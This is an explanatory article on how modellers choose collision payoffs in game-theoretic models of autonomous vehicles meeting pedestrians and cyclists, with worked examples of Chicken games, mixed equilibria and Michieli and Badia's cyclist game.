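# Setting payoffs for collisions in models of how autonomous vehicles interact with other road users

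## How a road encounter becomes a game with payoffs

A pedestrian and a car reach a crossing at about the same time, with no traffic light to show who has priority. Each can go or yield. Going works well if the other yields and very badly if the other goes too, so each needs some idea of what the other will do to choose well. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. Traffic researchers have long used it for merging and lane changes, and more recently for encounters with autonomous vehicles (AVs), meaning vehicles that are driving themselves.

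To turn the crossing into a game, a modeller has to assign each party a numerical payoff for every possible outcome, including a collision. The collision payoff is hard to choose because it puts a possible death on the same scale as seconds of waiting, which are easy to measure. Depending on the rest of the model, this choice can change the predicted behaviour a great deal or not at all.

### The two-by-two table

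The players are the pedestrian and the car's driver, human or automated. Each has two actions, go and yield. Each cell below gives the pedestrian's payoff first, then the driver's, and a higher payoff is better for that player. The numbers are invented for illustration, and one unit is the nuisance of one short wait.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −10, −10 (crash) | 0, −1 (pedestrian gets through first) |
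| **Pedestrian yields** | −1, 0 (car gets through first) | −1, −1 (both hesitate) |

A player who gets through first receives a payoff of 0, and one who gives way receives −1 for the wait. A crash is as bad as ten waits, so the crash penalty is −10. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each player prefers to go while the other yields, and the worst outcome is for both to go.

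The payoff when both sides hesitate is somewhat debatable, though the game is Chicken under both of the scorings described here. In this table, each side gets the same payoff as when it gives way, because it waits once in either case. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, scored it a little lower for a cyclist than giving way to an AV that drives on (3 against 5), because two parties who have stopped still have to settle who moves.

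### What the players do

If the car goes, the pedestrian gets −10 for going and −1 for yielding, so she yields. If the car yields, she gets 0 for going and −1 for yielding, so she goes. She therefore has no dominant action, meaning one that gives her a higher payoff whatever the car does. The car has no dominant action either.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Two of the four cells qualify. In the first, the pedestrian goes and the car yields. The pedestrian would get −1 instead of 0 by yielding, and the car would get −10 instead of −1 by going. In the second, the car goes and the pedestrian yields, and the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. The crash cell is not an equilibrium because either player would do better by yielding, and the cell where both yield is not one because either would do better by going. Both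 equilibria are pure, meaning that each player chooses one action with certainty.

The table doesn't favour one outcome over the other. Either something outside it, such as a priority rule or a habit, leads both players to expect the same outcome, or one of them moves first. If the pedestrian steps out and the car can see it, the car brakes because −1 is better than −10. Knowing this, she steps out. Real traffic includes both simultaneous and sequential choices, so a table with simultaneous choices describes only some encounters. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) timed speed changes in six collections of recorded vehicle trajectories and counted two changes as concurrent if they fell within 0.4 seconds of each other. In one collection, the changes were concurrent in 44% of 436 encounters between vehicles on conflicting paths and sequential in 49%.

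The game has one more equilibrium, which depends on the crash penalty. Suppose the car goes in one encounter out of ten. A pedestrian who yields always gets −1. A pedestrian who goes gets −10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of −1. She has no reason to prefer either action, so she loses nothing by going one time in ten herself. If she does, the car is also indifferent between its two actions. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one player chooses between actions with fixed probabilities. With these probabilities, both go and crash in 1% of encounters, and both yield in 81%.

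The probabilities can stand for things the modeller cannot see, such as how late a pedestrian is for work. Each person may be making a definite choice even though the crowd as a whole looks random.

### Rankings and magnitudes

Changing the crash payoff from −10 to −100 for both players leaves the ranking of outcomes and the two pure equilibria the same. In the mixed equilibrium, however, each player now goes one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, so crashes fall from one encounter in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

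Payoffs can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal payoffs only rank the outcomes, so any numbers in the right order will do. With cardinal payoffs, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that averaging over probabilities requires cardinal payoffs. Michieli and Badia needed them to estimate how often vehicles and cyclists collide. In a pure equilibrium, each player always does the same thing, and in the table above the players never crash, so the pure equilibria could not be used to estimate an accident rate. For a different game, in which a jaywalking pedestrian moves first and the car responds, Michieli and Badia noted that only the order of the payoffs affects the result.

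The size of a crash penalty can therefore matter when players weigh probabilities, but not when they only need to rank the outcomes. Because the example raises both penalties together, it hides the fact that the pedestrian's penalty determined the car's one-in-ten probability. This odd result follows from the general formula for mixed equilibria.

In standard game theory, one player's payoffs also cannot be meaningfully compared with another's. Multiplying all of the car's payoffs by ten while leaving the pedestrian's unchanged does not change the game. A penalty of −500 is severe for a player who loses 1 by waiting but mild for one who loses 400. A machine-error surcharge, the extra penalty a model assigns to a crash by an AV compared with the same crash by a human driver, likewise means little unless we know what the AV and the human driver would each lose by stopping.

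### When one side always yields

Suppose the car is an AV whose engineers treat driving on past a waiting pedestrian as a fault and score it −2 instead of 0. If the pedestrian goes, the AV gets −10 by going and −1 by yielding. If the pedestrian yields, the AV gets −2 by going and −1 by yielding. Yielding is now the AV's dominant action, so the pedestrian goes, and only one equilibrium remains. Raising the AV's crash penalty to 1,000 waits changes nothing, because the AV was already yielding.

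The AV in Michieli and Badia's cyclist game is in this position. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) worked out the consequences for a city. Pedestrians could cross with impunity wherever cars had room to brake, and AVs would be slow in dense centres. On today's streets, pedestrians usually yield even when they have the right of way, because a collision would harm them far more than the driver, and the driver might be drunk or not looking.

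The standard way to include that last worry, about what kind of driver is behind the wheel, is a Bayesian game, in which a player may be one of several types, here AV or human driver, with known probabilities. Suppose the pedestrian's crash penalty is still −10 and, as an extreme case, every AV yields and every human driver goes without looking. If 5% of cars have human drivers, a pedestrian who goes gets an average of −0.5, which is better than the −1 for waiting. If 20% do, the average is −2 and she waits. She switches from going to waiting at 10%, or at 1% if the crash penalty is −100. The size of her penalty therefore affects her behaviour, unlike the AV's penalty in the case where yielding is dominant.

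All this depends on the cyclist not knowing whether an AV or a human-driven car is coming. Michieli and Badia assume that she can tell them apart by their looks, so she doesn't have to weigh the two possibilities and plays one game against AVs and another against human drivers.

### Predicting, controlling and advising

Researchers build these models for different jobs, and a crash penalty that suits one job can be wrong for another.

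A modeller who wants to predict what people do needs the collision penalty that people act on, however unreasonable it looks, and the right account of how they choose, which may not be Nash equilibrium. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* reports that road users cannot be expected to behave in line with Nash equilibrium. If a modeller fits a penalty to observed behaviour while assuming the wrong rule of choice, the fitted value will partly reflect that error and be a poorer measure of how people regard a crash.

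An engineer who uses a game to control a vehicle chooses the payoffs as design settings. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the payoff for going or yielding at a stop sign is a weighted sum of a safety score and a score for obeying the traffic rule, and the engineer adjusts the weight between 0 and 1 to tune how the car drives. In their review of the field, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) point out that a model that only describes behaviour can leave more than one equilibrium, whereas a controller, which has to act, needs some way to select between them.

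Selecting the equilibrium that is best for the AV can be dangerous. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) give an AV three actions (keep its speed, slow down or stop) and a family two (wait or cross). The AV does best in the equilibrium where it keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the AV and −100 for the family. If both sides guard only against the worst case, the AV stops, the family waits and neither proceeds. A sensible driver might slow down while the family waits, but this is not a Nash equilibrium, because the AV gains by keeping its speed if the family is certain to wait. Lanzetti and colleagues recover that outcome by having each player allow for limited unexpected behaviour from the other.

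The collision penalty used to control an autonomous vehicle (AV) can differ widely from the one used to predict pedestrians' behaviour. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had volunteers cross in front of a slow AV. They used one model, Sequential Chicken, both to drive the vehicle and to describe the pedestrians. The model repeats the go-or-yield choice at every step of the approach and measures the penalty for a collision, U_crash, in seconds of lost time. The vehicle ran with a U_crash of 100 seconds, while the value that best fitted the pedestrians was 3 seconds.

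A model can match ordinary traffic closely and still have the wrong penalty for near-crashes. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a game's equilibrium to compute how a conflict gets resolved, without claiming that drivers solve games. After fitting, the model reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C., with an average position error of one metre. But the recordings were not enough to determine the weight that drivers put on avoiding a conflict, and 43% of simulated conflicts tighter than any in the data ended in a collision. The collisions disappeared after the team set that weight and a steering weight from safety and comfort targets and stiffened the penalty for contact.

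Advising on rules is a different task because a new rule changes the payoffs. If a pedestrian who goes is fined the equivalent of 2 waits, her payoff in the original table for getting through first drops to −2. Yielding becomes her dominant action and the car goes. A small but certain fine therefore removes one of the two pure equilibria, whereas even a much larger crash penalty leaves both in place. Michieli and Badia fined the cyclist in their model 15 and likewise got a single equilibrium, in which the cyclist yields and the AV goes. The fine alone was not enough, because it cut the cyclist's payoff for riding across in front of a stopped AV from 20 to 5, which is still more than the 3 they had originally given for both sides stopping. The result also needed the higher payoffs they assigned to yielding under the new rule, so anyone who cites the model in favour of fines should check that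 step.

### Whose loss goes in the cell

The crash cell holds one payoff for the pedestrian and one for the car. The pedestrian's fairly clearly represents injury or death, but it is not clear what the car's represents. A human driver may face a damaged car, a lost licence or distress. An AV has no interests of its own, so its payoff has to represent someone else's loss.

The choice of whose loss to count can change the structure of the game as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose the modeller counts only the owner's repair bill and sets it at half the penalty for waiting. Crashing (−0.5) is then better for the car than yielding (−1), so going becomes its dominant action, the pedestrian always has to give way, and the game is no longer Chicken. Counting the manufacturer's loss instead makes crashing worse than yielding again. Maclean's, in *the war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*,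 reported that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, and argued that a company with such a pledge would have to build cars that avoid any contact with pedestrians and cyclists.

A modeller can also use society's loss, which includes the pedestrian's injury, as the vehicle's payoff for a collision. This is a reasonable way to instruct a machine, but it counts the injury twice if someone later adds up both players' payoffs to compare two policies. Michieli and Badia's payoff for the vehicle also partly reflects the public's reaction to a crash, because they add a surcharge for machine error on the grounds that society accepts it less readily than human error.

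## Payoffs chosen by the modeller, including a higher penalty for machine errors

Many models of road encounters use payoffs that the modeller chose by judgement. Michieli and Badia give reasons for most of the payoffs in their cyclist game, including the higher penalty for machine errors. They took the human half of the game almost unchanged from an earlier model of Norwegian zebra crossings.

### The zebra crossing game

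Norwegian drivers must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing but not to a cyclist. A cyclist who meets a car there can wait, ride across and rely on the driver to brake, or get off and walk, which obliges the driver to stop. *The Zebra Crossing Game* (Torkel Bjørnskau, 2017) models this choice. The cyclist's three options and the driver's two give six outcomes. Bjørnskau ranked these for each player from 6 (best) to 1 (worst), without specifying how much better one outcome was than another.

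*Why did the Cyclist Cross the Road?*, a post on a University of Toronto course blog, explains the ranks. The cyclist's favourite outcome is to ride across while the driver yields, and the driver's is to go while the cyclist waits. Both rank the two collisions last. If the cyclist was walking, the collision ranks 2 for the cyclist and 1, the worst, for the driver, because the cyclist had obeyed the rules and will probably receive more compensation. If the cyclist was riding, the ranks swap.

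The cyclist moves first. If she rides, the driver gets 5 for yielding and 2 for crashing, so he yields. He also yields if she walks, and he goes if she waits. Riding therefore gives her 6, walking 5 and waiting 4. She rides and the driver stops, although by law she should wait and he may drive on. At three Norwegian crossings, Bjørnskau found that most drivers stopped for riding cyclists. The majority was smaller at one crossing, in a busy area where slow pedestrians held up cyclists anyway and cyclists lost little by getting off.

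These observations support the order of the payoffs but don't show how bad a crash is, because the prediction is the same whether the driver's payoff for a crash is just below the payoff for yielding or far below it.

Modellers can disagree even about how to rank the standstill that occurs when both sides yield. Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, rank it below yielding while the other goes, and call this game Leader. They use the name Chicken only when players prefer the standstill to letting the other through. Both games fit the looser definition of Chicken, which doesn't specify where the standstill ranks. Bjørnskau and colleagues think most people in real traffic have Leader preferences.

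### Magnitudes, and a second kind of vehicle

Michieli and Badia kept the six outcomes and the traffic rule. In their model, both sides choose at the same moment, as if at the last chance to act, and the vehicle is an AV with probability p and otherwise has a human driver. They also replaced the ranks with magnitudes, which they needed to estimate an accident rate. Each pair below gives the cyclist's payoff first and the vehicle's second.

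| Cyclist / vehicle | Bjørnskau's ranks | Payoffs with a human driver | Payoffs with an AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits / goes | 4, 6 | 8, 15 | 5, 7 |
| Waits / stops | 3, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 10 |
| Walks / goes (crash) | 2, 1 | −400, −400 | −400, −500 |
| Walks / stops | 5, 4 | 15, 7 | 15, 15 |
| Rides / goes (crash) | 1, 2 | −500, −200 | −500, −300 |
| Rides / stops | 6, 5 | 20, 7 | 20, 15 |

The AV's payoff for stopping in front of a cyclist who walks differs between sources, so it is worth checking when copying these numbers from a later paper. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reprints the game with −15, but its combined table, which averages the AV and human payoffs, has 7 + 14p in the same place, implying 21 for an AV. The table above uses 15, from the slides for Michieli and Badia's conference talk. The difference does not affect the AV's choice, since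 all three values are far better than the −500 for driving on.

Michieli and Badia gave collisions large negative payoffs and everyday outcomes small positive ones, so as not to overstate the importance of crossing a road. They ranked the outcomes by assuming that both players want above all to avoid a collision and, after that, to keep moving. They credit a 2017 paper by Meeder, Bosina and Weidmann, *Autonomous vehicles: Pedestrian heaven or Pedestrian hell?*, with inspiring most of the payoff relationships. These rules don't determine whether a penalty should be 500 or 5,000, and Michieli and Badia say they chose the cyclist's −500 "for the sake of argument".

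### The surcharge for machine error

The penalty for hitting a cyclist who is walking is 400 for a human driver and 500 for an AV. For hitting one who is riding, the penalties are 200 and 300, so the AV's penalty is 100 higher in both cases. Michieli and Badia argue that an evaluation error by a machine is worse than a human error and that society accepts it less readily. They cite no survey, court award or insurance figure for this claim or for the size of the difference. Surveys and judgement experiments could test whether people judge machine crashes more harshly.

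The extra penalty for a machine driver is also half the size of the reduction for a cyclist's fault. A vehicle loses 200 less if the cyclist was riding, and so in the wrong, than if she was walking.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain the same 100 points differently, linking the higher penalty to the cyclist's assumption that the AV is programmed to be as risk averse as possible. Public disapproval and a manufacturer's design setting may differ in size, so anyone reusing the extra penalty has to decide which of the two it represents before looking for evidence.

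The cyclist's own crash payoff is the same with both vehicles, −400 if she walks and −500 if she rides. This is reasonable if the number represents injury, because the same collision would injure her equally whoever was driving. The higher penalty for machine errors therefore gives her no direct reason to fear an AV more, and could affect her only by changing what she expects the AV to do.

Her payoffs for waiting are higher with a human driver (8 and 6) than with an AV (5 and 3). Michieli and Badia raised them because a human driver may be absent-minded, which makes waiting wiser. This seems to count the same risk twice, because the game already includes a probability that the driver goes, which makes waiting more attractive.

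### Three points that decide what the AV does

The cyclist's payoffs follow Bjørnskau's ranking exactly. The human driver's do too, except that stopping for a cyclist who walks and stopping for one who rides are tied at 7. The AV's payoffs differ from the ranking. Bjørnskau ranks going past a waiting cyclist as the driver's best outcome, but the AV gets only 7 for this and 10 for stopping while the cyclist also waits. Michieli and Badia justify the difference by describing AVs as risk averse.

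Stopping is the AV's dominant action. It gets 10 for stopping and 7 for going if the cyclist waits, 15 and −500 if she walks, and 15 and −300 if she rides. The 3-point difference when she waits matters more than the hundreds of points in the crash cells, because it makes stopping dominant. Without the extra penalty for machine errors, the AV would still stop every time. If it instead got more for going past a waiting cyclist than for stopping, it would face the same standoff as the human driver, and the cyclist could no longer count on it to stop.

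So the cyclist always rides against an AV. With a human driver there are two pure equilibria, in which either she rides and he stops or she waits and he goes. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each is indifferent between their two options. If the driver goes with probability q, the cyclist's average payoff is 20(1 − q) − 500q from riding and 6(1 − q) + 8q from waiting. These are equal when q is 7/261, or 2.7%. By the same calculation, the driver is indifferent when she rides with probability 14/221, or 6.3%.

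Whatever the chance that the driver goes, at least one of riding and waiting has a higher payoff for the cyclist than walking. She therefore never has reason to walk, although only walking would give her priority under the law. The same is true in Bjørnskau's model, for the simpler reason that once she knows the driver will yield, she might as well stay on the bicycle.

### From payoffs to accident rates

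Michieli and Badia simulated 100 million encounters from the mixed equilibrium, changing the share of AVs, and found that collisions became rarer as the share rose. This result follows from the payoffs alone, although they take it as support for the view that AVs will make crossings safer. Multiplying the two equilibrium probabilities gives a crash in 0.17% of encounters with a human driver, and an AV in the model never crashes because it always stops. A fleet that is half AVs must therefore have half as many collisions as one with none.

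The crash rate of 0.17% is hard to believe. It means one crash in about 590 encounters, so a cyclist with two such encounters a day would crash roughly every ten months. The game describes a last chance to act, which is rarer than an ordinary meeting at a crossing, but the rate still depends on payoffs that nobody measured. Michieli and Badia acknowledge that the exact probabilities depend on the values chosen, and claim only the broader pattern that players mostly yield because the risk is too high, but occasionally go.

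They repeated the simulation with vehicles travelling at about 30, 45 and 70 km/h, and gave the cyclist lower crash payoffs at higher speeds because the injuries would be worse. To estimate deaths from the number of crashes, they applied fatality rates from a World Health Organization report: about 10% at 30 km/h, 50% at 45 km/h and over 99% at 70 km/h. Faster traffic produced fewer collisions but more deaths.

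Michieli and Badia attribute the extra collisions at low speed to people crossing more often when the danger is smaller. That is a natural account of real behaviour, but it doesn't quite describe their equilibrium. In the calculation above, each player's payoffs determine how often the other goes. If the crash payoff were milder for the cyclist alone, the driver would go more often and the cyclist would ride exactly as often as before.

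They added random noise to the payoffs as a robustness check and found the same general trend. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the downward slope remains under any noise that leaves the AV better off stopping, however much the crash payoffs change. The noise would have to close the gap of 3 between the AV's payoffs for stopping and going when the cyclist waits to threaten the result.

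A longer version of the paper adds a game between two vehicles at a junction, either of which may be an AV. Here too the payoffs vary with speed. The second vehicle has more incentive to pull out when the oncoming one is slow, and fatal accidents are much more likely at high speed. In this version, Michieli and Badia also find that congestion, measured by how often both vehicles stop, rises with the share of AVs. When two AVs meet, neither knows that the other is automated, so both hold back. Michieli and Badia propose that vehicles communicate with each other to avoid this.

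### A fine that changes more than the fine

Michieli and Badia suggest stopping pedestrians and cyclists from dominating the road by taking away their priority and fining those who cross. In the resulting game, the cyclist waits and the AV goes. The table gives the original values in brackets.

| | AV goes | AV stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist waits** | 18, 10 (5, 7) | 15, 4 (3, 10) |
| **Cyclist walks** | −500, −400 (−400, −500) | 0, 5 (15, 15) |
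| **Cyclist rides** | −600, −200 (−500, −300) | 5, 5 (20, 15) |

All twelve payoffs are different, but the fine of 15 accounts for only two of the changes, those to the cyclist's payoffs for walking and riding in front of a stopped AV. The cyclist's crash payoffs drop by 100 because she would now share responsibility for the accident. The AV's crash payoffs rise by 100 to −400 and −200, the same as a human driver's in the original game, so the new right of way cancels the extra penalty for machine error.

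The result does not depend on the changes to the crash payoffs. The cyclist waits because waiting gives her 18 if the AV goes and 15 if it stops, the best she can get in each case. The AV goes because its payoff for driving past a waiting cyclist is now 10, and its payoff for stopping has fallen to 4. If the AV had kept its original payoffs of 7 for going and 10 for stopping, it would still have stopped, and both it and the cyclist would have waited at the crossing under the new rule.

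A fine can change what cyclists do, but it does not by itself make an AV drive on. Someone also has to reprogram the vehicle to treat its new priority as a reason to go. Michieli and Badia represent this in their model by changing two payoffs by hand.

### Other hand-set payoffs

A modeller can also distinguish between kinds of vehicle while giving them the same collision payoff. In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, Yoo and Slavkovik compare AVs that put people outside the vehicle first with AVs that put their passengers first. A pedestrian who crosses illegally doesn't know which kind is coming. In their numerical illustration, both kinds get −0.1 for a collision, but for yielding, the AV that puts people outside first gets 0 and the AV that puts passengers first gets −0.2.

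The passenger-first AV receives −0.1 for crashing and −0.2 for stopping, so going is its dominant action. Yoo and Slavkovik defend this ordering for collisions that are not severe, where the delay may seem worse than the risk. They add that the model concerns dilemmas in which a crash is unavoidable, and that in normal traffic such a vehicle would obey the law and yield at marked crossings. This restriction matters because the game would otherwise describe a car that runs into pedestrians at everyday crossings to save time.

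They also model a default AV that always stops, and set the pedestrian's payoff in the crash cell equal to her best payoff, reasoning that the crash cannot happen. This makes going her dominant action, but it confuses how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. With the usual negative payoff in that cell, she would still go whenever she was sure that the AV would stop. The choice of payoff would affect her decision only if the AV sometimes failed to stop, and in that case the crash penalty should count.

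Some published examples barely penalise a dangerous outcome. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, illustrates merging with a matrix of payoffs. If the other vehicle merges early, one vehicle gets 2 for yielding and 1 for accelerating. If the other vehicle merges late, it gets 5 for yielding and 3 for accelerating. Yielding is better by one or two points in either case, so this vehicle always yields. The matrix is only meant to show the format, but anyone who reused it would fix the vehicle's behaviour without deciding how heavily to penalise a collision.

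### Payoffs computed from arrival times

Instead of choosing numbers, a modeller can calculate them from speeds and distances. Michieli and Badia do this in their jaywalking game, where a pedestrian decides whether to cross or stay out and the car then keeps its speed or brakes. The payoffs are differences between three times, in seconds:

- t_a is the time the pedestrian needs to cross. At 1.4 metres per second and with a lane 3.75 metres wide, it is 2.7 seconds.
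- t_c = d/v is the time the car needs to reach her at its present speed v from a distance d.
- t_c′ = (√(v² + 2ad) − v)/a is the time it needs if it brakes. The acceleration a is −2.5 metres per second squared.

| Outcome | Pedestrian's payoff | Car's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stays out | t_a − t_c′ | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses, car keeps its speed | t_c − t_a | t_c − t_a |
| Pedestrian crosses, car brakes | t_c′ − t_a | t_a − t_c |

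Working backwards from the car's decision gives three cases. The examples use a car at 30 km/h.

| Condition | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| t_a < t_c | She crosses and the car keeps its speed | Car 25 m away: t_c = 3.0 s |
| t_c < t_a < t_c′ | She crosses and the car brakes | Car 13.5 m away: t_c = 1.6 s, t_c′ = 2.8 s |
| t_a > t_c′ | She stays out | Car 12 m away: t_c′ = 2.1 s |

The modeller doesn't have to choose a payoff for a collision here, but the formulas still give it a very small negative value. A pedestrian who steps out 12 metres in front of the car would be in its path when it arrived, and would get −0.6. At 13.5 metres she clears its path with a tenth of a second to spare and gets +0.1. The payoffs for a collision and a very near miss therefore differ by less than one second. This small difference doesn't affect her choice as long as she knows all three times exactly,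 because then only the order of the payoffs matters. If she had to allow for a chance of being wrong, a penalty this small would make her reckless.

Michieli and Badia ran the game a million times with AVs and again with human drivers. Starting distances were between 10 and 50 metres in both cases. AVs averaged 30 km/h and reacted at once, while human drivers averaged 50 km/h and took 1.5 seconds to react. Their conference slides give the results:

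| Result | AV | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses, vehicle keeps its speed | 59.82% | 32.23% |
| Pedestrian crosses, vehicle brakes | 21.07% | 4.19% |
| Pedestrian stays out | 19.12% | 63.58% |

Pedestrians cross in front of 81% of AVs and 36% of human-driven cars. Much of this difference comes from the assumed speeds. Whether someone can get across in front of a car that doesn't brake depends only on the car's speed and distance, so reaction time doesn't affect the gap between 60% for AVs and 32% for human-driven cars. An AV averaging 50 km/h would also give 32%. The AV results seem to come from a slightly higher average speed than the stated 30 km/h, which should give about 69% in the first row. An average of 35 km/h gives the reported 60%.

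In a further run, the pedestrian assumed that a human driver would react in about one second, while the real reaction time was 0.8 seconds plus a random delay. She underestimated the reaction time in about 3% of cases, and 0.036% ended in an accident. These crashes come from a misjudgement, unlike those in the cyclist game, where players deliberately take a small risk. The size of the crash penalty influences only the choice to take such a risk.

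### Weighing safety against the rules

Models that control a vehicle often combine calculated times with weights set by the engineer. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds up weighted scores for efficiency, comfort and safety. The efficiency weight is higher for more aggressive drivers. The safety weight is 1 when the two vehicles' choices conflict, for example when both accelerate, and 0 otherwise, which makes the conflict penalty much like the crash cell in a two-by-two table.

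The stop-sign model in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* multiplies a safety score by an adjustable weight, β, and a rule score by 1 − β. It has no separate cell for a crash. The rule score is 0.5 for yielding. For going, it is 1 if the vehicle reached the junction before everyone whose path it crosses, and 0 otherwise.

The safety score depends on T_s, the time the AV needs to clear the junction, and T_c, the time the other vehicle needs to reach the AV's position. Yielding scores θ₁(T_s − θ₂T_c) and going scores θ₃(T_c − θ₄T_s), where the four θs are constants that tune the vehicle's behaviour. If several vehicles are on conflicting paths, the scores are summed. Going gets a bonus if the other vehicle is likely to stop for someone else.

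Suppose all four constants are 1. The AV arrived first and needs 4 seconds to clear the junction, but another vehicle is 2 seconds away and not slowing down. Yielding has a safety score of 2 and a rule score of 0.5, while going has a safety score of −2 and a rule score of 1. The AV yields if β is above 1/9 and goes if it is below. Multiplying θ₁ and θ₃ by ten would lower that threshold to 1/81, so we can infer little from β about how cautious a vehicle is unless we also know the θs.

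In a simulation in the same paper, an AV using the rule score alone arrived first, went, and crashed into a vehicle that failed to yield. With the safety score included, it stopped in time. An earlier paper by the same group describes a way to learn β and the θs offline from example decisions, so engineers don't have to pick them by hand.

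## How predicted behaviour changes when the crash values change

In the opening example, the pedestrian's crash penalty determined how often the car went. In every game of Chicken in which both players randomise, each player's crash penalty determines how often the other goes.

### A formula for the mixed equilibrium

Let one player's payoffs be g for going while the other yields, y when both yield, s for yielding while the other goes, and −L for a crash. Suppose the other player goes with probability q. Going then gives the first player an average of g(1 − q) − Lq, and yielding gives y(1 − q) + sq. In a mixed equilibrium the two averages are equal, which gives

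q = (g − y) / ((g − y) + (L + s)).

The formula calculates q, the other player's probability of going, from the first player's payoffs alone. By going instead of yielding, the first player gains g − y if the other player yields and loses L + s if the other player also goes. In the opening table these amounts are 1 and 9, so q is one in ten.

When the crash penalty L is large, the probability q that the other player goes is roughly (g − y)/L. Doubling L therefore roughly halves q. Halving g − y has the same effect, and g − y is usually a difference of a few points between the payoffs of two everyday outcomes.

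The fraction is also a threshold. Suppose the first player already knows how often the other side goes, perhaps from years of using the same crossing. That player does better to go if the frequency is below the fraction and to yield if it is above. Here a heavier penalty does change its bearer's behaviour, because it lowers the risk they will accept. The effect of a penalty on its bearer therefore depends on whether the other side's behaviour adjusts to the payoffs, as it does in equilibrium, or is fixed.

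### Heavier penalties in the cyclist game

The first row below is the mixed equilibrium between the cyclist and the human driver in Michieli and Badia's game. The other rows apply the formula after changing only the crash penalties.

| Crash penalties | Cyclist rides | Driver goes | Crashes per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (cyclist 500, driver 200) | 14/221 (6.3%) | 7/261 (2.7%) | 170 |
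| Driver's raised to 300 | 14/321 (4.4%) | 7/261 (2.7%) | 117 |
| Driver's raised to 2,000 | 14/2,021 (0.7%) | 7/261 (2.7%) | 19 |
| Cyclist's doubled | 14/221 (6.3%) | 7/511 (1.4%) | 87 |
| Both doubled | 14/421 (3.3%) | 7/511 (1.4%) | 46 |

In the second row, the human driver has the same crash penalty as the AV, including the machine-error surcharge. Crashes fall by almost a third, but only because cyclists ride less often. Drivers go exactly as often as before, even at ten times the original penalty. This is odd, since drivers now have more reason to stop and cyclists should, if anything, feel safer. It happens because drivers must sometimes go in a mixed equilibrium, and none would if cyclists still rode as often as before.

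The rows that double the cyclist's penalty for a crash while riding also double her penalty for a crash while walking, from 400 to 800. If only the riding penalty increased, getting off and walking would become worthwhile, and the two-action formula would no longer apply.

The small payoffs matter at least as much as the surcharge. Raising the driver's payoff for a standstill from 1 to 8 cuts riding to 3.3%, whereas the surcharge of 100 cuts it to 4.4%. It is therefore probably a mistake to spend far more time justifying the crash penalty than the standstill payoff.

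There is also reason to doubt that anyone would play this equilibrium. On average it gives the cyclist about 6.1 and the driver about 1.4. If she rides and he stops, they get 20 and 7, and if she waits and he goes, 8 and 15. Both players do worse by randomising than in either pure equilibrium, so people who use the same crossing every day have good reason to settle on a rule about who goes first.

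### An AV that stops at any penalty

None of this applies to the AV in the same game, because stopping is its dominant action with or without the surcharge. The AV would still stop if the crash penalty were removed altogether, since it gets 15 for stopping in front of a cyclist who crosses and would get 0 for hitting her.

Swapping the AV's two payoffs for meeting a waiting cyclist, so that it gets 10 for driving past her and 7 for stopping, turns the game into Chicken. It then has the same two pure equilibria as the game with a human driver. In the mixed equilibrium, the cyclist rides with probability 3/318, or 0.9%, and the AV goes with probability 17/522, or 3.3%, so they crash in about 31 encounters per 100,000. Without the surcharge, the cyclist would ride with probability 3/218, or 1.4%, the AV would still go 3.3% of the time, and they would crash in about 45 encounters per 100,000.

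This AV goes slightly more often than the human driver, who goes 2.7% of the time, because the cyclist's payoffs for waiting are lower with an AV. Riding is then more attractive to her, so the AV has to go more often to keep her indifferent between riding and waiting. In a mixed equilibrium, payoffs meant to represent an AV's caution can therefore make it more aggressive.

### Cyclists who cannot tell the vehicles apart

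Michieli and Badia assume that the cyclist can recognise an AV, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider unrealistic. They combine the two halves of the game by averaging the AV's payoffs with the human driver's, weighted by the AV share p, and treating the result as one vehicle. When the cyclist waits, this vehicle gets 15 − 8p for going and 1 + 9p for stopping, so it can go in equilibrium only while p is at most 14/17, or about 82%. Above that share, the only equilibrium is for the cyclist to ride and the vehicle to stop.

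The threshold does not depend on any crash payoff. A human driver gains 14 by driving past a waiting cyclist and an AV loses 3, so the threshold is the AV share p at which 14(1 − p) equals 3p. If the AV preferred stopping by 14 points instead of 3, the threshold would be 50%. Below the threshold, the surcharge has some effect because the averaged vehicle sometimes goes. With half the fleet automated, the surcharge lowers the cyclist's probability of riding in the mixed equilibrium from 2.5% to 2.1%.

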